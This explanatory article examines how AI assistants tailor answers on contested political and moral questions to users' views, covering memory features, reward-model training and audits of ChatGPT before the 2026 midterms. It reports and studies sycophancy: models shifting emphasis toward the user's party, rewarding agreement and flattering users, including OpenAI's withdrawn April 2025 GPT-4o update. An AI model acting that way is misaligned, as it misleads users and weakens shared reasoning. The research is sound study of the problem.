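# Tailoring political and moral answers to each user's views: effects, risks and design options

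## What it means to tailor an answer to a user's views

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude can personalize their answers, which means changing them according to information they have or infer about the user. That information can come from the current conversation or from memory, a product feature that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. Few people object when an assistant takes account of a nut allergy or a preference for short replies, but people disagree about whether it should take account of a user's beliefs when answering questions about taxes, abortion, immigration or an election.

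### One question, four answers

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask an assistant, "Should taxes on the wealthy go up?" Ana has used it to write flyers for her union, and Ben has used it to draft letters to his local paper against a new business tax. The assistant could answer them in four ways.

| Version | What Ana reads | What Ben reads |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | "Supporters say a rise would bring in revenue and reduce inequality. Opponents say it would discourage investment, and that people have a claim to what they earn." | The same text |
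| Different in style | The same four arguments with the same weight, as short bullet points | The same four arguments with the same weight, in longer paragraphs that explain the technical terms |
| Different in emphasis | "A rise could pay for public services and narrow a wide gap in wealth, and many people see it as basic fairness. Critics worry about investment." | "A rise could discourage investment and push money abroad, and many people feel that earners have a claim to what they make. Supporters point to the revenue." |
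| Different in conclusion | "On balance, yes, they should go up." | "On balance, no, they should not." |

The useful distinction is between style and substance. Substance is the claims, arguments, evidence, sources and conclusion of an answer, and the weight each receives. Style is tone, length, reading level, format and choice of examples, as long as these don't change the substance. If Ana's example were a school that the tax keeps open and Ben's were a workshop that it closes, the examples would serve as arguments for and against the tax, so the substance would differ. A view-matched answer is one whose substance has moved toward what the user already believes, whether in its emphasis or its conclusion.

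A change of emphasis is harder to spot than a change of conclusion, because every sentence can be true and Ana never sees Ben's answer. It is also the more realistic worry. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) traced the partisan tilt that memory added to ChatGPT's election answers mainly to what the answers stressed. Researchers look for such differences with audits, which are systematic tests of what a system shows to different users, real or simulated. Audits of political answers often score slant, the degree to which an answer favors one political side on a stated scale. Slant is distinct from personalization, so an assistant that gives Ana and Ben the same left-leaning text is slanted but not personalized.

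### The formal definition

A language model, the software underneath an assistant, produces text one word at a time (strictly one token, which may be only part of a word). At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. The notation for this is p(w_t | w_<t), where w_t is the word at position t and w_<t is everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, define personalization by adding one term, U, for the user:

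p(w_t | w_<t) becomes p(w_t | w_<t, U)

Suppose a model has written "On balance, taxes on the wealthy should". Without U, it might give "rise" a probability of 0.5 for every user, whereas with U it might give 0.7 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben (these numbers are invented). Each later word depends on the words already written, so a modest tilt early in an answer can carry through the rest of it.

If U changes none of the probabilities, there is no personalization. Ana and Ben would probably still get different wording, because assistants usually choose each word partly at random. Even one user who asks twice gets two different texts. An auditor therefore has to show that answers differ more between users than between repeats of the same request by one user.

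The formula doesn't specify which words change, so it covers both a friendlier tone and a reversed verdict. It also doesn't specify how the model obtains U. Kirk and colleagues distinguish explicit signals, such as a stated preference or a rating, from inferences that the system draws from conversational cues. They exclude cases where a user chooses a chatbot that already suits her, because the system has not adapted to her. They also don't assume that the user would endorse a personalized answer on reflection.

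### Facts, public questions and private choices

Tailoring means different things for different kinds of question. "How much revenue did the last tax rise bring in?" is a factual question, so its answer is the same for Ana and Ben. An assistant can explain the figure differently to each of them, but if it changes the figure to suit each of them, it misinforms at least one.

Whether taxes should rise is a contested question, one on which informed people disagree partly because their values differ. An answer can therefore lean Ana's way without containing an error. Tailoring is still a problem because both users will live under the same tax law and have to argue about it with each other, which is harder if each has heard a strong version of one case and a weak version of the other.

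Personal moral choices are different because the user's values are part of the question. If a Catholic asks how to think about her own end-of-life care, an adviser who ignored her faith would not be answering her question. Kirk and colleagues count this kind of respect for a user's values among the benefits of personalization. The topic alone does not determine which kind of question a user is asking. A single conversation about abortion can include factual questions about medical risk, a contested question about what the law should permit, and, for some users, a decision about their own pregnancy.

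### Bubbles, chambers and polarization

Users bring about much of this tailoring themselves, as two voters show. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Maham Javaid describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia graphic designer who spent hours going over his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a self-described liberal Democrat who asked Claude for links to progressive groups and for strategic options in the Los Angeles mayoral race. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

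Her request for progressive sources is an example of selective exposure, people's tendency to choose content that agrees with their views over content that challenges them. A filter bubble is a narrowed range of information that a system's personalization produces without the user deliberately choosing it. If Claude had supplied progressive sources months later, on another subject and unasked, that would have been a step toward one. The idea is part of the debate over recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks posts, videos or search results for each user. Assistants make selective exposure and filter bubbles harder to tell apart, because a preference that a user states once can keep shaping answers long after she has forgotten stating it.

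An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly hear their own views repeated; some authors add that its members distrust outside voices. Even a group chat can be an echo chamber, with no algorithm involved. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. One opinionated sentence in a question can trigger it, even if the model has no memory of the user. Johnson had noticed this tendency and told NPR that ChatGPT was "kind of a people pleaser".

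Polarization has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Issue polarization is a growing gap between groups' positions on policy or moral questions, such as between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's positions on the top tax rate. Affective polarization is growing dislike and distrust between political groups, whatever their positions. For example, Ana and Ben could like each other much less than they did last year even if their views on taxes hadn't changed.

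Tailoring can also do harm without polarizing anyone. Epistemic risk is the risk that people become less accurate, more overconfident or less able to reason from shared facts. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, described the worry to NPR: "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". On that account, Ana could keep the same opinion and still be harmed if she became surer of it than her knowledge warrants.

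### Reading the numbers

Studies of these effects use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation is the usual spread of a measure, roughly how far a typical person sits from the average. The conversion is a division:

effect in SD = (average in the treated group − average in the comparison group) / SD

If support for a wealth tax, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, has a standard deviation (SD) of 25, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. If opinions also follow a bell curve, that effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, while an effect of 0.5 SD would move them to about the 69th.

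Interpreting a difference in standard deviations (SD) requires knowing what varies. The Center for Information Technology Policy reported a difference of 0.12 SD in the slant of ChatGPT's answers, or about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. That SD describes variation among answers. An experiment that reports a difference of 0.12 SD in people's attitudes measures something else, so the matching numbers would not mean that the answers' slant fully carried over to people's attitudes.

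A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that comes from studying a sample. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In the Pew Research Center survey *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) estimated that 49% of US adults use chatbots, with a margin of error of 1.6 points, giving an interval of 47.4% to 50.6%. The interval does not account for errors caused by badly worded questions or people misremembering.

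Intervals matter most for null results. Two experiments might both fail to detect any effect of view-matched answers on attitudes. If the first has an interval from −0.03 to 0.05 SD, it is compatible with at most a tiny effect. If the second has an interval from −0.30 to 0.40 SD, its null result is almost uninformative, because the interval is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

### How many people ask

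AI assistants have quickly become common. In August 2024, 33% of US adults told Pew that they had ever used a chatbot. By February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues report, 49% had, though the question was worded slightly differently, and 24% were using one daily. Fewer people use chatbots for news, but the share is growing. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of adults get news this way at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, although only 1% prefer it to other ways of getting news.

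Even fewer people use chatbots for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) puts the share at 8% of U.S. adults in mid-October, just before the midterms. Some wanted practical information, such as where to vote. But according to the regional news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of this group looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% sought suggestions on how to choose a candidate. That last group is about 3% of all adults, or several million people.

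The Center for Information Technology Policy cites estimates ranging from Pew's 8% to 40%, the higher figure from the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic nonprofit, and the Carter Center. Pew's margin of error was 1.5 points, so sampling error cannot explain the fivefold gap. The Center for Information Technology Policy says the result depends "on how you ask", and the other polls support this.

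The share of adults who count as users depends heavily on how the analyst defines a user. In Haner's survey, 15% of adults got news from chatbots "often" or "sometimes". Including the 20% who answered "rarely" raises the share to 35%. Asking about a broader subject also raises the share. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in April that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves as many as 44% who sometimes do. Pew's survey came six months later and asked about one particular election, so growth over time does not explain the difference between the two results.

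Polls also differ in whom they ask and about what. The newsletter caucusai reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. That figure measures intention, and registered voters are more politically engaged than adults in general. In Britain, one in five adults reported using a chatbot or an AI search service for information about the May 2026 elections, according to the newsletter anchorchange. Counting AI search brings in many more people. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries that now appear above search results, and 10% were not sure whether they did. Someone who looks up a candidate and reads one of these summaries may not think of it as asking an AI.

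For personalized answers, the low figure is the better guide to deliberate election use, because reading a search summary differs from consulting an assistant that remembers the user's politics. But it understates political use in general, because a survey about the midterms misses questions people ask in years with no election, such as those about rent control or a nephew's transition.

### From one answer to a divided society

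Tailored answers can divide a society only if four things happen in turn. The system has to learn the user's view. The substance of the answer has to change as a result. Reading the answer has to change the user's opinion, confidence or feelings toward the other side. Finally, these changes have to occur in enough people, and in the right pattern, to divide the society.

Kirk and colleagues describe the final step as accumulation, in which models reinforce many individuals' biases and society becomes polarized. However, the direction of each person's shift matters as much as the number of people affected. If Ana's answers draw her left and Ben's draw him right, they move further apart, whereas a slanted assistant that draws both left by the same amount shifts public opinion without changing the distance between them. Earlier steps can also fail. The system may know Ben's politics but not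 use them, or Ben may enjoy a flattering answer without changing his views.

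## How a user's views reach the model and change its answer

A language model keeps no record of Ana between requests. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are the same for her, Ben and everyone else using that version. Information about her can therefore affect an answer only if it arrives as text alongside her question or has already shaped the weights. Stated views, earlier messages, custom instructions, memory and account data arrive as text, while users' ratings shape the weights.

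### Text that the user writes

A user's views reach the model most directly through the question itself. If Ana types "I think the rich should pay more. Should their taxes go up?", her opinion becomes part of the input. A user can also reveal a stance without declaring one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks why "so-called experts" lie about climate change. In both cases, the user can see the text that reveals their view and can remove it by rephrasing the question.

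The model also receives earlier messages from the same chat, because the software sends it the conversation so far with each new question. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, built a chatbot that worked this way and had 38 US college students use it for two weeks. By the end, the average student's conversation ran to about 34,000 tokens, perhaps 25,000 words. A complaint about a landlord in the first week would still be in the input when the student asked about housing policy in the second. The user can scroll up and read all the earlier messages, and a new chat starts without them unless memory carries them over.

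Custom instructions, such as "I'm a libertarian, so skip the moralizing", are text that a user writes once and the product adds to later chats. Users can read, edit or delete them in the settings. An instruction written for one purpose still applies in chats that have a different purpose.

### Memory and account data

With memory, the user usually doesn't write the text that reaches the model and may never see it. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) divides the process into four stages: the records themselves, the selection of records for a given question, the wording of the selected records, and their delivery to the model. The text can go in the system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation), a hidden message just before the user's own, a tool that the model can call, or a file. The wording stage deserves more attention than it gets, because the same chat could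 produce either "Ana drafted a flyer for a union rally" or "Ana is a left-wing activist", and these would probably lead to quite different answers.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of relationship advice, personalized a model's answers in two simple ways. In one, a model turned each participant's questionnaire into a short persona, so that a score of 4 out of 5 became "often stays on task". In the other, it summarized the participant's earlier sessions and updated the summary after each day. Both texts went into the system prompt, and the researchers told the model how to use them. Such guidance may not be necessary. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) put personas alongside prompts without any instruction, and the answers still changed.

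Commercial systems are more elaborate. The comparison below is based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Personal Intelligence*, and a Google help page on the same feature.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can draw on | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail | Topics that it saves during chats; on paid plans, searches of past chats | Past chats, custom instructions, and connected Google apps including Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube |
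| What the user can inspect | A summary of memory, and a list of sources under some answers | Every saved topic, and links to any past chats it cites | Past chats and settings; answers sometimes explain which information they used |
| How to switch it off | Turn off memory, or open a temporary chat marked "Unpersonalized" | Pause or reset memory, and turn off chat search separately | Turn off personalization for one chat, or disconnect apps |
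| How to remove a fact | Delete the saved memory, the original chat and any other source | Delete the topic; deleting the chat is not enough | Delete the chats that contain it and disconnect the app that holds it |

Claude and ChatGPT differ in how their memory handles political views. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude saves political or religious topics only if the user opts in, and it shows a notice each time it does. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information that the user shares.

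Users who inspect ChatGPT's memory may still be unable to trace its effect on an answer, because the memory summary can leave out details and the list of sources may not show everything that shaped the response. Memory can also affect an answer before the model reads any evidence, because ChatGPT may use remembered details to write its web searches. OpenAI gives the example of using a user's location and diet to search for restaurants. If ChatGPT used Ben's views in the same way to research his tax question, it could find pages that favor those views, and even a balanced summary of the pages would favor them too.

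Account data reaches the model in similar ways. ChatGPT may use the name on the account when its setting for referring to past chats is on. Gemini can use saved data from Search and Maps once the user connects those services, and Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* says that connecting apps is off by default. A surname or home town is weak evidence of a person's politics, but a year of searches and YouTube viewing is much stronger, and few people would think of sharing that history as telling an assistant how they vote.

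### Inferring politics that nobody stated

Models can infer a person's politics from what they write about other topics because opinions, hobbies, jobs and vocabulary are correlated in the text the models learn from. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to guess people's political side from their writing. They tested the models on 3,511 Debate.org members who had listed themselves as Republicans or Democrats, and on about 2,000 Reddit users, whom they labeled by their well-received comments in a conservative or a Democratic forum.

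The results are F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing here gives about 0.5. GPT-4o scored only about 0.6 from a single text outside the politics category. When the researchers pooled its most confident guesses about each person, the score rose to 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. Explicitly political texts gave 0.750 on Debate.org and 0.829 on Reddit, so the non-political writing on Reddit was nearly as revealing. Texts about religion, economics, science and health were more revealing than those about sports, music or fashion. Some of the revealing words were cultural, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift".

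Pooling helps because weak clues add up. If each text pointed to the correct party 60% of the time, and the texts were independent, a majority vote over 11 of them would be correct about 75% of the time. One person's texts are never fully independent, so each adds less than this suggests. But an assistant with memory may have hundreds of chats to use.

These scores probably overstate how well a model would do with ordinary users, because everyone in the samples was a partisan and the model had only two options. Jain and colleagues came closer to normal use. After the two weeks of chats, they asked two models to describe each student's politics and had the students rate the descriptions. 71% of the students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's. A model that said "liberal" every time would also have matched 45%, since 17 of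 the 38 students called themselves liberal or very liberal. The ratings may also be inflated because people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves. But the models declined to guess when the chats revealed too little, which lowers the percentages without producing a wrong profile.

In the same study, the model's political explanations moved closer to students' views only to the extent that it had inferred those views correctly. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, a 2025 study of ChatGPT itself, supplied personas' remarks through memory and custom instructions without naming a political side. The answers aligned with the politics that the remarks implied.

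A model can adjust its answer to a user's politics without writing "this user is a Republican" anywhere. In the notation of the previous section, U can be any text that shifts the probabilities of the next word. This limits what a ban on storing political topics can achieve. For example, a note that Ben runs a small construction firm in rural Texas is ordinary professional context, but it is also evidence of how he probably votes.

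### Why training on approval favors agreement

Ratings change a model's answers more slowly and less visibly. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Users can turn the setting off, but they can't see what a trained model learned from their past ratings, and whatever it learned affects everyone's answers.

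The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | u) = σ(r_u(y₁) − r_u(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

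Here y₁ and y₂ are two answers, u is the user who rates them, and r_u is the score that predicts that user's choices. The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%.

Suppose Ana compares a balanced answer with one that takes her side, and the balanced answer is 0.3 better in quality. On quality alone, she would choose the agreeing answer with probability σ(−0.3), or about 43%. If her pleasure at agreement adds 0.5 to that answer's score, it leads by 0.2, and she chooses it with probability σ(0.2), or about 55%. Her comparisons would then favor the worse answer more often than not, even if she sincerely says she values balance.

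A 55% preference looks harmless, but training can enlarge it. Shapira and colleagues analyze the standard objective, which rewards high scores and penalizes straying from the original model. Its ideal solution is

new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × e^(β·r(y))

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is the strength of the optimization. Suppose the original model gives Ana the balanced and the agreeing answer equally often. With a lead of 0.2, the agreeing answer's share becomes 55% at β = 1, 73% at β = 5 and 88% at β = 10. The starting point matters as well: if the original model agreed only 1% of the time, β = 10 would take it to about 7%. A model with a firm grip on a fact therefore has some protection. A question like Ana's has no single right answer to hold on to, so there is more room for the reward to move it.

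Shapira and colleagues also tested whether real reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the majority, where the corrections had the higher average score.

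The best-known case in a real product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to memory and other features. Its early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. As Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported, OpenAI said the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and it withdrew the update. This is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, not a controlled test, so it doesn't show how much the clicks contributed.

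### One reward model for everyone, or one for each user

Most systems drop the subscript u from the formula and fit one reward model to everybody's ratings, which changes what the model can learn about politics.

Suppose each user scores an answer as its quality plus w × slant, where slant is +1 for a left-leaning answer and −1 for a right-leaning one. Ana's w is 0.5 and Ben's is −0.5. When two equally good answers lean opposite ways, their scores differ by 1 for each user, so Ana picks the left-leaning answer 73% of the time and Ben picks it 27% of the time. If their questions are neutrally worded and they rate the same number of pairs, the left-leaning answer wins half of the pooled comparisons, so the shared reward model learns no political preference.

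Now suppose their questions reveal their sides. The answer that agrees with the asker wins 73% of both Ana's and Ben's comparisons, so their preferences don't cancel out. A shared reward model can then learn to reward agreement even though its data are perfectly balanced between left and right. Shapira and colleagues make this point formally, and they conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs up or down. An assistant trained this way still needs some clue to the user's side before it can agree, and memory can supply one. Kelley and Riedl describe personalization in similar terms, as information that helps a model predict which response will earn a reward.

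A reward model fitted to Ana alone doesn't need any clue to her views in the input. It learns from her choices that w is 0.5, just as it might learn that she likes bullet points, because her ratings don't mark which preferences are matters of style. An assistant trained on that reward would lean left for her even on a neutrally worded question in an empty chat, and no memory file would show why. Kirk and colleagues argue that inferring traits from conversation raises the risk of profiling, while learning from explicit ratings does more to reinforce the user's existing selections. Researchers have built personalized reward models for experiments, but the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as their makers describe them, work by adding information to the input.

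### Whether preference data do reward agreement

All of this depends on how much raters favor agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) provides the best current evidence. It examined three large collections of human choices between answers: HH-RLHF, from paid crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, from visitors to a public site; and Community Alignment, from annotators in five countries. An automated grader, which matched the majority of human labelers on 92% of test items, scored how far each answer agreed with the user. The gap below is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

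| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for more agreeable answers is weak overall, and ties were the most common outcome in all three collections. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The invented 55% in Ana's example falls within that range. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people reward flattery, since much of the preference is for agreeing with users who are right.

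In every collection, though, the gap is larger for contested moral claims than it is overall. This category is the closest match to Ana's question, but the match is imperfect because the category includes personal disputes and the grader puts claims that rest on faith or values under a separate label. The gaps also aren't adjusted for quality, so an agreeable answer may sometimes have won because it was clearer. An earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues (2024), which Shapira and colleagues cite, did control for truthfulness and other qualities, and still found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

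The differences between the columns suggest that agreement depends partly on how developers collect ratings. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, has the largest gap on invalid moral claims, as expected under the conjecture about self-rating. But the collections also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so this is only weak evidence.

Replacing human raters with a language model that grades answers against a written rubric doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that rubrics for appealing values can reward agreement. One for "social harmony" favored answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. The researchers picked 20 such values that seemed likely to cause trouble, then trained a small model on rubrics for them and on opposite versions of the same rubrics. Inappropriate agreement averaged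 39.9% with the values emphasized and 36.9% with them suppressed, and the difference grew as training went on. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

Raters who like agreement do not necessarily like personalization. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators preferred the answer written with access to personal memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer written without them in 41.9%. When the prompt pushed the model to personalize more aggressively, preference for the answer without memories rose to 49.3%. A reward model trained on those choices would discourage conspicuous uses of memory, but it might not discourage subtle changes of emphasis that raters didn't notice.

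## How much assistants' answers vary with the user

An assistant with memory can pick up a user's politics, and training on approval can make it more likely to agree with that user. Researchers have found effects on political answers ranging from barely measurable shifts to assistants siding with almost anyone. The most realistic test, run inside people's own ChatGPT accounts just before the 2026 midterms, found a small average shift toward each user's party. Most studies that found large effects gave the model much clearer evidence of the user's politics, and some measured something other than slant.

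### An audit inside people's own accounts

The Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intentions, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. Between October 31 and November 3, a browser extension then sent a set of political questions through each participant's account. ChatGPT could draw only on information from that person's ordinary use, and the amount could vary widely between participants.

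Political scientists chose the questions. Some were about candidates' positions, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stand on corporate corruption. Others were about the current administration ("How have the tariffs affected the country?") or local election news. In the voting-advice questions, the user named a priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for.

The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, then scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most pro-Democratic) to +3 (most pro-Republican). The judges read the four answers to each question side by side, in shuffled order and without labels showing which ones had used memory.

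### Subtracting the noise

Since ChatGPT's answers vary even between repeats of one request, an auditor who asked Ana's question once with memory on and once with it off would mix up random variation with the effect of memory. The second memory-off answer solves the problem, because the gap between the two memory-off answers shows how much slant varies by chance. The calculation is

excess difference = average gap between memory-on and memory-off answers − gap between the two memory-off answers

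where a gap is the distance between two slant scores, whatever its direction.

Suppose Ana's memory-off answers score 0 and −1, and her memory-on answers both score −2 (invented scores). The memory-on answers differ from the memory-off answers by 2 and 1, an average of 1.5. The memory-off answers already differ from each other by 1, so the excess is 0.5. With only one answer of each kind, the auditor might have found a difference of 2 and attributed all of it to memory.

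Across all users and questions, the excess was 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. If memory had no effect, chance would produce an excess this large less than once in a thousand such audits.

The excess can understate how far memory moved the answers. Ana's average score moved by 1.5 points, from −0.5 to −2, but her excess was only 0.5. The 0.12 SD could therefore reflect somewhat larger movements in individual answers. It is also somewhat unclear how the researchers calculated the excess. Their summary subtracts the gap between two memory-off answers, while their diagram subtracts the gap between answers "in the same setting", which would include the memory-on pair. If memory makes answers more erratic, subtracting only the memory-off gap would count the extra randomness as an effect of memory.

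A separate measure tracks the direction of the shift. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 SD toward the participant's own side (toward Democrats for Democrats and toward Republicans for Republicans). This measure doesn't require subtracting noise, because random movements to the left and right cancel out over many answers. The statistical evidence for this shift is weaker than for the excess (p < 0.05 versus p < 0.001).

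### How large the shift is

If the shift was the same size for both parties, memory moved Democrats' and Republicans' answers about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) further apart, which is less than 0.2 points on the judges' scale. Few readers would notice that in a single answer. But some answers may have shifted much more than the average. If memory moved 60% of answers 0.5 SD toward the user and 40% of them 0.5 SD away, the average shift toward the user would also be 0.10 SD.

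The researchers published two examples in which the score changed far more than average. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer scored 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs, the answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on.

The Ohio answer became more balanced by moving toward the user's party, so a shift toward the user is not always a shift away from neutrality. The excess difference shows that memory changed the slant, but not that personalized answers contain "more partisan slant", as the Center for Information Technology Policy summarizes its first result. Testing that would require comparing how far the slant is from zero in answers with and without memory.

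The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. Answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage from the Center for Information Technology Policy that Nieman Lab quoted. The slant therefore most likely came from emphasis.

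OpenAI's own estimate of political bias is even lower. MediaPost reports that the company found signs of it in fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses. Most responses are about recipes, code or homework, so this figure is a poor guide to bias in political ones. If 1% of responses were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones. OpenAI looked for bias within single answers, such as covering one side more fully or using language that amplifies the user's slant. Ana's and Ben's answers could therefore differ slightly in emphasis and both pass the test.

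Memory changed the slant of answers most on news-related questions. Columbia Journalism Review had pointed out that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the news that chatbots present, so this result fills a gap. The finding makes sense because describing a campaign rally involves more choices about what to include than listing a candidate's positions.

Some features of the design probably make the audit understate personalization as a whole. With memory off, ChatGPT can often still see the account holder's full name, approximate location and usage data, so the audit measures only what memory adds to any tailoring based on those. Participants could also hide parts of an answer before sharing it, and they may have hidden the most personal parts. However, the results may not apply to users in general or to ordinary weeks, because the 160 participants had all agreed to install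 a research extension and the audit covered four days before an election. The researchers call the results preliminary and warn that the numbers may change in their full report.

### When the model knows which side the user is on

Earlier, simpler tests told the model the user's politics. *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (Lazovich, 2023) did this with ChatGPT-3.5. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) followed several models through the campaign. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reported that the models were "sensitive to steering". Assistants have since changed so much that these results are mainly of historical interest.

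A team at the State University of Campinas in Brazil used the same approach on 21 newer models, including members of the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama families (La Banca, 2026, *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*). The researchers asked about Brazilian political issues with no information about the user, with the user described as left-wing, and with the user described as right-wing. With no information, 20 of the 21 models fell left of the scale's midpoint, some only barely, and Grok 4.1 fell to the right. When told the user's politics, every model moved toward that side.

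The team ranked the models on a "chameleon index" of how much their answers changed with the user. Llama 3.1 8B's answers changed least, and those of Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 Nano changed most. Model size did not explain the ranking. Answers on public safety and the economy varied more than answers on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. The answers differed in substance because, according to La Banca, they left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's view, though they weren't factually wrong.

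The Brazilian result shows that models can adapt to a user's views and tend to do so when the user gives a plain cue. It is much weaker evidence about what they do without one. If a user opens with "I'm on the right", a model may take this as a request for a right-leaning answer, much as it would take "I'm a vegetarian" as a request for vegetarian recipes when the user asks what to cook.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, used a less direct cue. They had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play users with five political identities, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but they argued for their views on immigration, elections and vaccines in conversations with ChatGPT-4o and Grok. According to the abstract, the chatbots moved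 toward the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations.

That number is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the researchers told each simulated user to try to win the argument, and to end the chat with one codeword if it had convinced the chatbot and another if it saw no hope of doing so. The codewords therefore measure agreement as judged by a model playing a committed partisan, which might count "you raise a fair concern" as a victory. Second, some of the positions were easy to accept. A chatbot could agree, without contradicting itself, that people have a right to question official medical claims, which was part of the populist's position on vaccines, and that immigration benefits the economy, which was part of the mainstream liberal's position on immigration.

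The other measure was cosine similarity. Software converts each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction. As a baseline, Bisbee and colleagues paired chatbot replies with statements by the same persona on the same topic, but from other conversations. Replies were more similar to the statements they actually answered. But any reply, even a rebuttal, tends to repeat words from the message it answers, so not all of the extra similarity is agreement. The similarity also grew by only about 0.016 over ten rounds, when average scores were mostly between 0.7 and 0.8.

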